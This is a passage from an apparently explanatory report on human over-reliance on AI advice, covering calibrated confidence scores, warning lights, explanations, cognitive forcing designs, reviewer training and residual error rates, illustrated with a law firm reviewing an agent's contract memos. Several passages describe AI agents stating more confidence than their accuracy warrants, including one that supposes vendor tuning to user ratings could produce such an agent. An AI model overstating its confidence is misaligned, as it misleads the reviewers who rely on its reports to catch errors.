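Consultancies have had similar failures. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government, after an academic found invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The following month Deloitte said it would correct citations in a report on health workers for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. In both cases Deloitte's own review missed the errors, and outsiders found them by looking up the sources. Two reports are weak evidence of how common such errors are in consulting, since clients keep much of this work private.

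Surveys can estimate what share of people use AI output without checking it, but they rely on self-reports. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes in their work. These are shares of workers rather than outputs, so someone who occasionally skips checking a routine email counts the same as someone who never checks anything.

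## Presenting advice so that errors are easier to catch

Every sentence in the contract memo looks equally reliable to the lawyer. To make errors easier to catch, the firm could add confidence scores, explanations or the text of the contract, or hide the memo until the lawyer has written down an answer. Researchers have tested versions of all of these, and the ones that help often slow people down or lead them to reject good advice.

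### What a calibrated score promises

An agent's confidence scores are well calibrated if its claims are right as often as the scores suggest. Suppose two agents each reach 100 conclusions and attach the same scores to them:

| Stated confidence | Conclusions | Right, first agent | Right, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 32 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 26 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 68 |

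The first agent is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the lawyer sees the same scores from both. If the lawyer rechecked only the 60 conclusions scored below 95%, they would review 16 of the first agent's 18 errors and 24 of the second agent's 32.

A common summary is the expected calibration error. If row *j* has *n*ⱼ of the *N* conclusions, a stated confidence of *s*ⱼ and an actual accuracy of *a*ⱼ, the error is

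Σ (*n*ⱼ / *N*) × |*a*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ|

The error is zero for the first agent and 14 percentage points for the second. A low error isn't enough, because an agent that is right 82% of the time and puts "82%" on every conclusion also has an error of zero, but its scores don't help the lawyer decide which conclusion to check.

Even modest miscalibration can make AI advice less helpful. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the stated confidence was calibrated, 7.2 points when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. Only about a quarter of the people shown miscalibrated confidence noticed the problem.

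In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. People followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected its correct advice more often, and their overall results didn't significantly improve. It seems better to fix the AI's confidence scores than to warn people about them.

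### When the label doesn't fit the answer

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their own answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points when the confidence label matched the answer, meaning high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one. It rose by only 2 points when the label didn't match, which could be due to chance. People who started with the wrong answer usually kept it if the AI gave the right one with low confidence. Those who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it if the AI gave a wrong one with high confidence.

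Fregosi and colleagues call labels that fit "well calibrated", but this is a stricter standard than the table's. The first agent in the table is perfectly calibrated and still puts 95% on two wrong conclusions. The 20 points therefore show how much a label helps when it is right about the case at hand, and no real agent's labels are always right. In the experiment, labels fitted 8 of the 15 puzzles marked high or low. If the average gains apply to each puzzle, the gain across all 15 was about 12 points.

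It's also unclear how much of that the labels caused, because nobody saw the advice without them. The fitting and misfitting labels were on different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may have contributed too.

Participants rated advice as more useful when it was labelled high confidence than when it was labelled low confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label was accurate affected their ratings much less. A vendor that adjusts its product to user ratings could therefore end up with an agent that expresses too much confidence.

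### A traffic light for doctors

Warnings can also come from sources other than an agent's own confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

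Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of the trial, the rating was the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

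Doctors who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. The score also measures more than whether a doctor rejected a wrong diagnosis. According to the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2026), the most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points, and doctors earned further points for listing evidence and next steps.

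The trial can't separate the effects of the two additions, because every doctor saw both or neither. The light is the more likely cause of the higher scores, because it could single out a bad recommendation. ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so knowing it could only make a doctor more or less cautious overall. But half the recommendations were wrong, so greater caution alone might also have raised the scores. Adding two groups, one shown only the accuracy figure and one shown only the light, would separate the effects.

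The overall result also doesn't show what happens when the light is wrong. Suppose a lawyer catches 40% of wrong memos without a light. With one, the lawyer reads the red memos closely and catches 70% of the wrong ones, but skims the rest and catches only 20%. If the light turns red for 60% of wrong memos, the lawyer's overall catch rate rises to 50%. If it turns red for only 30%, the rate falls to 35%, which is worse than having no light. With these figures, the light has to flag more than 40% of wrong memos to improve the catch rate.

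Lights may also work less well on real errors than on the planted ones in the trial, which none of the three rating models had made. When GPT-5.1 makes a mistake itself, it may still be confident when it rates the recommendation, and the other two models may make the same mistake. A firm should therefore test a light on its agent's own past errors before showing the light to anyone.

### When an explanation is worth reading

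Explanations are meant to help people spot faulty reasoning, but many experiments have found that they leave over-reliance unchanged or increase it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the effort of checking. People weigh that effort against the benefit of being right, and in most earlier experiments checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to add up estimated calories for each ingredient to check an AI's total might as well estimate the meal's calories themselves.

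For a lawyer deciding whether to check a memo, a simple version of this account is

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *e* is the chance that the memo is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* the lawyer's loss if it goes unnoticed and *c* the effort of checking. Suppose the chance of an error is 5%, the check would catch 80% of errors, and a missed error would cause the lawyer ten hours of trouble. Checking is then worth up to 24 minutes of the lawyer's time. If the agent improves until only 1% of its memos are wrong, checking is worth about five minutes. As agents improve, checking has to take less effort, or reviewers will have good reason to stop. The firm may lose far more than the lawyer from a missed error, so skipping the check can make sense for the lawyer but still be bad for the firm.

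Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. In harder ones, people who saw an explanation followed fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or came with a hard maze.

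In a 2024 experiment with 200 people, Butz and co-authors in Munich found nearly the opposite pattern. Explanations that listed the factors behind an AI's prediction reduced over-reliance on easy decisions, but the effect disappeared as the decisions got harder. The type of explanation may account for the difference. Following a proposed route through a maze is much easier than finding one, however large the maze. A list of factors doesn't make a difficult judgement any easier to check, because the reader still has to decide how much each factor matters.

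Much of the reasoning in a legal memo resembles a list of factors. "Clause 12 exempts the sale of a whole business, and this is such a sale" clearly explains the wrong answer, and the lawyer has to search the file to find the fault. Leaving the explanation for the reader to finish doesn't seem to solve this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

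### Putting the evidence on the page

Checking takes less effort if the source is already on the screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI gave a true-or-false verdict on each claim, along with its level of certainty. Participants could open the AI's two source documents on the same page, then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

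About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that provided links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. The tasks differed, but the higher rate here fits the cost-benefit account, because opening a box takes less effort than following a link. In an early trial, participants concentrated so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit for each claim.

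Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Neither made a significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts:

| What participants saw besides the evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Plus reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
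| Plus reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The last column shows that people who received a written explanation opened fewer documents, probably because it seemed to summarise them. This did no measurable harm here, but it could be more dangerous when the explanation leaves out an important detail, such as a later amendment.

Overall, participants distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones with a *d′* of about 1.0, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in the used-car experiment. The tasks differ too much to attribute that gap to the evidence. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without it.

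Evidence displays also depend on which documents the agent selects, and a reader shown only clause 12 won't see the amendment. A better display would show the clause beside every later document that mentions it, including those the agent didn't use. A separate text search could find these documents, so the amendment would appear even if the agent missed it.

### Making people think first

Other designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, slow the user down without changing the advice. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

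*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose a similar-tasting substitute with fewer carbohydrates for the ingredient that had the most. One group saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it. Another chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. A third had to wait 30 seconds, with an on-screen message attributing the delay to the AI processing the image.

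Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The reviewers who most need help may benefit least, because the designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

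Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing designs made people less likely to follow correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. This suggests that at least some of the improvement came from people being more reluctant to accept any advice, which would lower accuracy with an agent that is nearly always right.

Forcing designs also don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

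Answering first would take much longer for the contract memo than for choosing an ingredient. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to reach a provisional view, sixty contracts will take an extra 20 hours. A quicker version would hide the memo until the lawyer had spent five minutes listing the documents and facts that could change the answer, which would add five hours for the sixty contracts. A lawyer who had listed "later amendments" would then have a reason to notice that the memo mentions none. Nobody seems to have tested this version, but it is meant to catch omissions, which confidence scores and citations mostly don't address.

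A second opinion is another form of friction. Raees and Papangelis list two studies of second opinions that had positive results. A lawyer who can choose when to request a colleague's view will do so mainly when already in doubt. To catch errors that the lawyer confidently accepts, the firm would have to assign some second reviews itself, at random or according to the stakes. Each assigned review could double the time spent reviewing a memo.

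### Adjusting to the user's trust

Friction wastes less time if it appears only when the user is likely to need it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to do this by asking people to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Some participants answered school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms.

Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

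The researchers then changed the display according to each person's last trust rating. People saw reasons why the AI's answer might be right if their rating was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong if their rating was above 8. In most settings, this worked better than showing the same explanation every time. Doctors who always saw supporting reasons made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none.

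Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to help people with the science questions. The results cover only questions where people had first disagreed with the model and their trust was low or high:

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
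| Correct final answers | 58% | 68% |

A ten-second pause after the advice also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help people with low trust. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no further reasoning. People shown the supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra time.

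The method would be hard to use in a law firm. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem, which gave them a sound basis for adjusting their trust in the AI. They also reported that trust each time. Lawyers rarely get such feedback and would soon tire of being asked how much they trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's earlier results with the AI instead, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported. If the estimate is wrong, the interface could show a lawyer who already doubts good advice more reasons to reject it.

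High trust is sometimes justified. If the agent is much more accurate than the lawyer, giving reasons for doubt may do more harm than good. For high-stakes memos, a firm could still include a counter-explanation without measuring trust. For example, a memo could say, "This conclusion would be wrong if a later amendment changed clause 12 or if the buyer competed with the supplier," which gives the lawyer two specific things to look for.

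### Seven successes, five failures and six blanks

Raees and Papangelis also found that the methods in their 22 studies improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, reduced it in five and had no explicit effect in six. The methods that improved it included cognitive forcing and second opinions. Those with no explicit effect included showing the AI's uncertainty and giving explanations that offer examples or list the factors the AI used.

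These totals don't mean that a new design has a 7 in 18 chance of working. The negative group includes difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, which are conditions people work under, not remedies. A study can also appear in more than one group. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments count as positive for their findings on effort and as negative for those on task difficulty. The entry for uncertainty displays is based on a single study.

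The experiments averaged 309 participants, but most methods were tested in only one or two experiments. Nearly all the experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most tasks had a single right answer. Most studies measured a short series of one-off decisions, so they can't show whether people start clicking through a warning after seeing it every day for six months. A design that worked on pictures of meals is a reasonable candidate for contract memos, but the firm would have to test it.

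To test whether a new display helps lawyers catch more errors in memos, a firm may need to plant hundreds of errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 75%, it would need about 55 planted errors with the old display and 55 with the new one. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 with each, and more if the same few lawyers reviewed them all.

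## Training users to rely on advice appropriately

Changing the display is one way to help a lawyer catch a bad memo, and training the lawyer is another. People use the word "training" for at least four things, which should have different effects:

| Training | What the lawyer might learn | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| How models work and fail | An agent can cite a real clause for something the clause doesn't say | What the lawyer looks for |
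| A warning | One memo in ten is wrong | How often the lawyer checks |
| Practice with feedback | Which of 12 practice memos were wrong, and why | How well the lawyer tells right memos from wrong ones |
| Onboarding to one system | This agent often misses amendments stored apart from the contract | Which memos the lawyer checks hardest |

In signal detection terms, a warning mainly makes people less willing to accept advice. Practice and onboarding should improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. Teaching people how models work could have either effect, depending on whether they can apply the knowledge to the memo they are reviewing.

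### Twenty hours of training and three planted errors

Before their traffic-light trial, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained to use AI resist wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that randomised trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's registration, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required at least ten hours of instruction, including hands-on practice.

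The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors then graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
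|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had bad advice. If the whole loss fell on those three, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. If the errors also made doctors doubt the good recommendations, some of the loss fell on the other three cases, and the loss on each bad-advice case would be lower.

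The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't remove the effect of the errors, but it can't show whether training reduced that effect, because there was no untrained group. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented almost half the loss. If they would have lost 14 points, as the trained doctors did, it prevented none. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would have needed four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each with and without errors in the advice.

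### Trained doctors with and without a model

An earlier trial by the same team has a similar gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared 58 doctors who had all taken AI training. Those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. In Goh and colleagues' trial, which included no such training, access to GPT-4 added only 2 points.

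The course may explain some of the improvement, but the doctors in Pakistan also had more room to improve. They scored 43% without a model, while Goh and colleagues' doctors scored 74%. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between the unaided doctors and the model each group closed. In Pakistan, GPT-4o alone scored 39 points higher than the unaided doctors and 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so those who used it closed about 70% of the gap. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the doctors who used it closed an eighth of the gap. This is weak evidence that training helps people benefit from a model, since the doctors, countries and models all differed.

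The trained doctors still left a lot of good advice unused. They did better than GPT-4o in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university where Qazi works. Qazi said that these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. Someone who knew when to follow GPT-4o and when to overrule it would have beaten it overall, but the doctors scored lower. In the planted-error trial, similarly trained doctors followed too much bad advice. Both results suggest that the doctors had trouble distinguishing good advice from bad, so telling them to trust the AI more, or less, wouldn't have solved the problem.

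### What a four-minute text did

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, compared trained students with a small untrained group. They recruited 36 students in their last year of school in Estonia. Nineteen read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of real mistakes, and spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction.

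All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles meant for children four or five years younger, and each puzzle came with ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong, and the students accepted those 52.1% of the time.

| | Brief introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right suggestions ignored | 19% | 37% |

The difference for wrong suggestions could be due to chance, since with so few students the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. The rise in ignored right suggestions was statistically significant. The measure of discrimination, *d′*, was about 0.7 for the brief introduction and 0.4 for the full text. That drop could also be due to chance, but there is no sign that the full text made students better at spotting mistakes.

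If the percentages are accurate, the full text would improve students' choices only if ChatGPT were wrong more than 71% of the time. If ChatGPT were right 90% of the time, students with the full text would accept about one fewer wrong suggestion and ignore 16 more right ones for every 100 suggestions.

Students who rejected a wrong suggestion also usually failed to find the right answer, solving the puzzle in only 22 of 69 cases. Similarly, a lawyer who doubts the memo's claim that no consent is needed still has to find the amendment.

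Some other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who reduced over-reliance by telling people that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments.

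### A two-hour workshop for pupils

A longer course that included practice had more encouraging results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of the pupils learned why fluent answers can be wrong. They then worked in small groups, where they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it and revised it if necessary.

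Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out important information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

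The workshop group mostly rejected prompts that deserved rejection, which is what training should achieve. But *d′* rose only from 0.28 to 0.53, and the increase could be due to chance. The pupils' final answers are a better sign of skill. Pupils who had not attended the workshop wrote worse answers when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they kept it, but workshop pupils did not.

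School timetables determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The pupils were also judging prompts, and an incomplete prompt is like a request in which a lawyer leaves out the buyer's steel mill, so the study is better evidence that training can improve requests than that it can improve the review of a finished memo.

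### Warnings and the ease of checking

Warnings would be a quick way to train users if they worked. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided whether each patient had a disease, which depended on whether the sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 samples, all of the same type.

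| Warning | Wrong advice accepted without it | Wrong advice accepted with it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: 20% of recommendations are wrong | 29% | 13% |
| Second experiment: AI can be biased and make errors | 30% | 17% |
| Third experiment: same general warning | 35% | 32% |

People accepted 98% to 99% of the right advice with or without a warning, so the warnings in the first two experiments reduced over-reliance without making people reject much more of the right advice. In the third experiment, the difference was small and could be due to chance. That experiment also included people who worked without the AI, and they misclassified only 4% of the same samples. People who used the AI after reading the warning made eight times as many errors.

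The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had never seen a warning still misclassified 24% of these samples, significantly more than the 6% among people who had never used the AI. People who had seen the warning misclassified 15%, which wasn't significantly different from 6%.

Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. In their first experiment, people told that 80% of recommendations were correct accepted 20% of the wrong ones, while people told that 20% were wrong accepted 13%. That difference could be due to chance, but a firm loses nothing by writing "one memo in ten is wrong" instead of "90% accurate".

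Knowing the error rate isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. In the first experiment, people who received no figures estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, fairly close to the true 17%, yet they followed more wrong advice than any other group.

Much of the contrast with the Estonian students is probably due to how easily the advice can be checked. Anyone who doubts the advice about a tissue sample can look at the cells again, but a student who doubts ChatGPT's solution has to solve the puzzle, and may reject a right answer because working it out is too hard. Checking a contract memo is more like solving the puzzle, so a warning should also list what the lawyer needs to check. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same warning with advice that is easy to check and advice that is hard to check.

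### People who know AI but misjudge themselves

Reviewers also need to recognize when a question is beyond their knowledge so they can ask a colleague. People who know more about AI may be worse at this. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes two studies led by Aalto University in Finland. In the first, 246 people used AI to solve 20 problems from the US law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy tended to be more confident and less accurate about how well they had done. The second study, with 452 people, found the same.

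These correlations don't show that a course makes people overconfident, since people who consider themselves good with AI may be more confident in general. Still, the correlations are a reason not to exempt a firm's AI enthusiasts from review training.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found a related problem among 185 medical students. After a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Their accuracy improved in 65 cases and worsened in 26. Students in both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Apparently they could tell that the AI had changed their minds but not whether the change was an improvement. The researchers recommend discussing such cases with a teacher afterwards, though they didn't compare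 students with and without that discussion.

Using AI for longer may not be enough to teach people to judge information for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they assessed information with and without a chatbot. They did better while using it, but their accuracy on items they assessed alone afterwards declined over that period. Tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot may explain part of the decline.

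### Teaching where one system is weak

A lawyer can't learn from a general course which memos from a particular agent to distrust. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a way to teach people when to rely on a particular AI. They recorded people's answers with and without the AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words, such as clear motorways at night.

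New users first read a card with the AI's overall accuracy, its accuracy on several types of case and the average person's accuracy. Each lesson then had three steps:

1. The user answers an example and may use the AI's answer.
2. The user finds out whether they and the AI were right.
3. The user sees what type of case it was, how well people and the AI do on that type, and whether to rely on the AI for it.

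At the end, users repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Explicitly describing the types of case seems important, because in the team's earlier work only half the participants identified them correctly on their own.

The researchers tested the lessons on blurred road images in which people had to spot traffic lights:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
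| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with AI, simpler lessons | 80.4% |
| People with AI, full lessons | 82.6% |

The full lessons produced a statistically significant gain of 5.4 points. Greater trust in the AI can't explain all of this gain, because people and the AI were about equally accurate. Someone who switched between their own answer and the AI's at random would still have scored about 79%. The participants must have learned when to use the AI, or become better at spotting traffic lights.

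The simpler lessons used a different set of case types and left out the third step. The full lessons' 2.2-point lead over them could be due to chance, so some of the gain may have come just from practising with feedback. Everyone saw the card, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

The lessons had no effect in a second test, which used multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5. People scored 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them. The AI's weaknesses may have been harder to recognise from the questions, or people may already have relied on the AI about as well as they could.

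Onboarding would help the lawyer in the earlier example, who could have raised their score from 74 to 87 by following the agent on domestic contracts but not on foreign law. A real firm might not find such a clear pattern, but it can look for one by sorting its graded memos by type of contract and type of error.

The results also need to make sense to the people who read the memos. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that everyday users can't tell what a benchmark score of 85% means for them, and suggests simple reports of how a model is likely to behave. "It missed the amendment in 6 of 40 test files" would be more useful to a lawyer than a benchmark score.

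### Better judgement or more suspicion

A training programme should lead reviewers to reject wrong advice more often without a similar increase in how often they reject right advice.

Many studies of training can't show whether it improves people's judgement or just makes them more resistant to advice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 participants played the part of a language model going through its training, while others watched a video about the history of AI. They then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular reason, or recommended a hotel. The role-play reduced the odds of complying with the chatbot by 42%. But compliance fell in all three cases, so the result could reflect general resistance. Among those who did pay, people who had done the role-play gave more to the charity and less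 to the chatbot that gave no particular reason, which may be a hint of better judgement.

Course evaluations are an even poorer guide to whether training has worked. The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT, but they ignored more of its right answers. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their own AI knowledge and attitudes predicted neither how they used the chatbot nor their scores. Attendance records may help a firm show that it has met a legal duty to train staff, but they aren't evidence that anyone reviews memos better.

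A firm can test its training fairly by training staff in two waves. Suppose 20 of its 40 lawyers, chosen at random, take the course first, and then all 40 review the same ten memos, five of them wrong. Each group completes 100 reviews of wrong memos and 100 of sound ones. The firm could then compare the two groups' catch rates with a margin of error of about 14 points, or more if some lawyers are much better than others. It can also compare how often each group rejects sound memos, since training may raise the catch rate partly by making lawyers more suspicious of every memo.

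### A programme for reviewers

No study has tested a full programme for people who review an agent's legal memos. The existing evidence would support trying something like this:

| Part | What the firm would do | Evidence | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Hold one two-hour session | Clerc and colleagues saw changes in behaviour two days after a workshop of this length | Whether one hour or ten would work better |
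| Briefing | Spend 20 minutes on how the agent searches, how often it is wrong and on which contracts | Vicente and Matute had mixed results with warnings | Whether a list of weak spots helps without practice |
| Practice cases | Have each lawyer judge 12 short extracts with the contract file at hand | Mozannar and colleagues improved results on road images | Legal work, and the best number of cases |
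| Feedback | Reveal the answer after each case, show which document proves it, and repeat the cases the lawyer got wrong | Shaw and Nave improved discrimination with feedback and payment together | How much each step adds, and whether the benefit lasts once feedback stops |
| Repetition | Hold a half-hour session every three months and after each major change to the agent | None | How quickly the effect fades |

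The practice cases should come from the agent's own past work and include omitted amendments as well as invented notice periods. Some cases should look suspicious but be correct, such as a sound memo with an unexpected conclusion, so that lawyers can't do well just by rejecting anything odd.

About half the extracts could be wrong at first, so that the lawyers see enough errors to learn from. That is far more than they will see at work and might make them too suspicious. A final set with one or two wrong extracts in ten would be closer to normal, though the studies don't show which mix works best.

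Each lawyer should write down a decision and a reason before seeing the answer. A lawyer who rejects the steel memo because "AI can't be trusted" has made the right decision but learned nothing that will help with the next memo. If a lawyer rejects it because clause 12 was amended, they have learned something useful, and the trainer can ask how they found the amendment and whether the same search would work on other contracts.

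The three-month interval is a guess. A firm could set a better one by running drills between sessions to see when catch rates start to fall. It should also have lawyers occasionally answer a question without the agent to keep up their research skills.

If the first group of trained lawyers catches more errors but also rejects many more sound memos, adding hours of training is unlikely to help. The firm should first check whether the practice cases contained too many errors and whether the lawyers learned any specific signs of a bad memo.

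## How much error gets past the combined checks, and what checking costs

A wrong recommendation does damage only if it gets past every check. The residual error rate is the share of all the agent's recommendations that are wrong and people still accept after the checks. It depends on how often the agent is wrong and what share of its errors each check misses.

### Multiplying the misses

Let *e* be the share of memos that are wrong, *c*₁ the share of those that the first check catches, and *c*₂ the share of the remaining errors that the second check catches. The residual error rate is

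*r* = *e* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂)

and every further check adds another factor.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 memos and 100 are wrong. An AI judge catches 60 of them and a lawyer catches half of the other 40, so 20 get through, for a residual error rate of 2% (0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5). A 60% catch rate is realistic for an automatic check. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into scientific papers.

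A check stops an error only if somebody acts on the warning. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food assistance payments, assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so only 64% of the detectable errors are corrected.

A firm should measure *c*₂, its lawyers' catch rate, on memos that the AI judge has passed. It is easy to test the lawyers on a typical mix of wrong memos instead, but that can overstate the rate, because the judge removes many of the obvious errors before the lawyers see them. If the lawyers catch half the wrong memos in a typical mix but only a quarter of those the judge missed, 30 wrong memos get through instead of 20, and the residual error rate is 3%.

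### When both checks miss the same errors

A lawyer who catches half of all errors can catch a much smaller share of the errors the judge misses, because both miss most omissions. Half of the 100 wrong memos contain a false statement, and half leave out a document such as the steel amendment. The judge catches 90% of the false statements and 30% of the omissions, while the lawyer catches 80% and 20%.

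| | Wrong memos | Judge catches | Lawyer catches | Get through |
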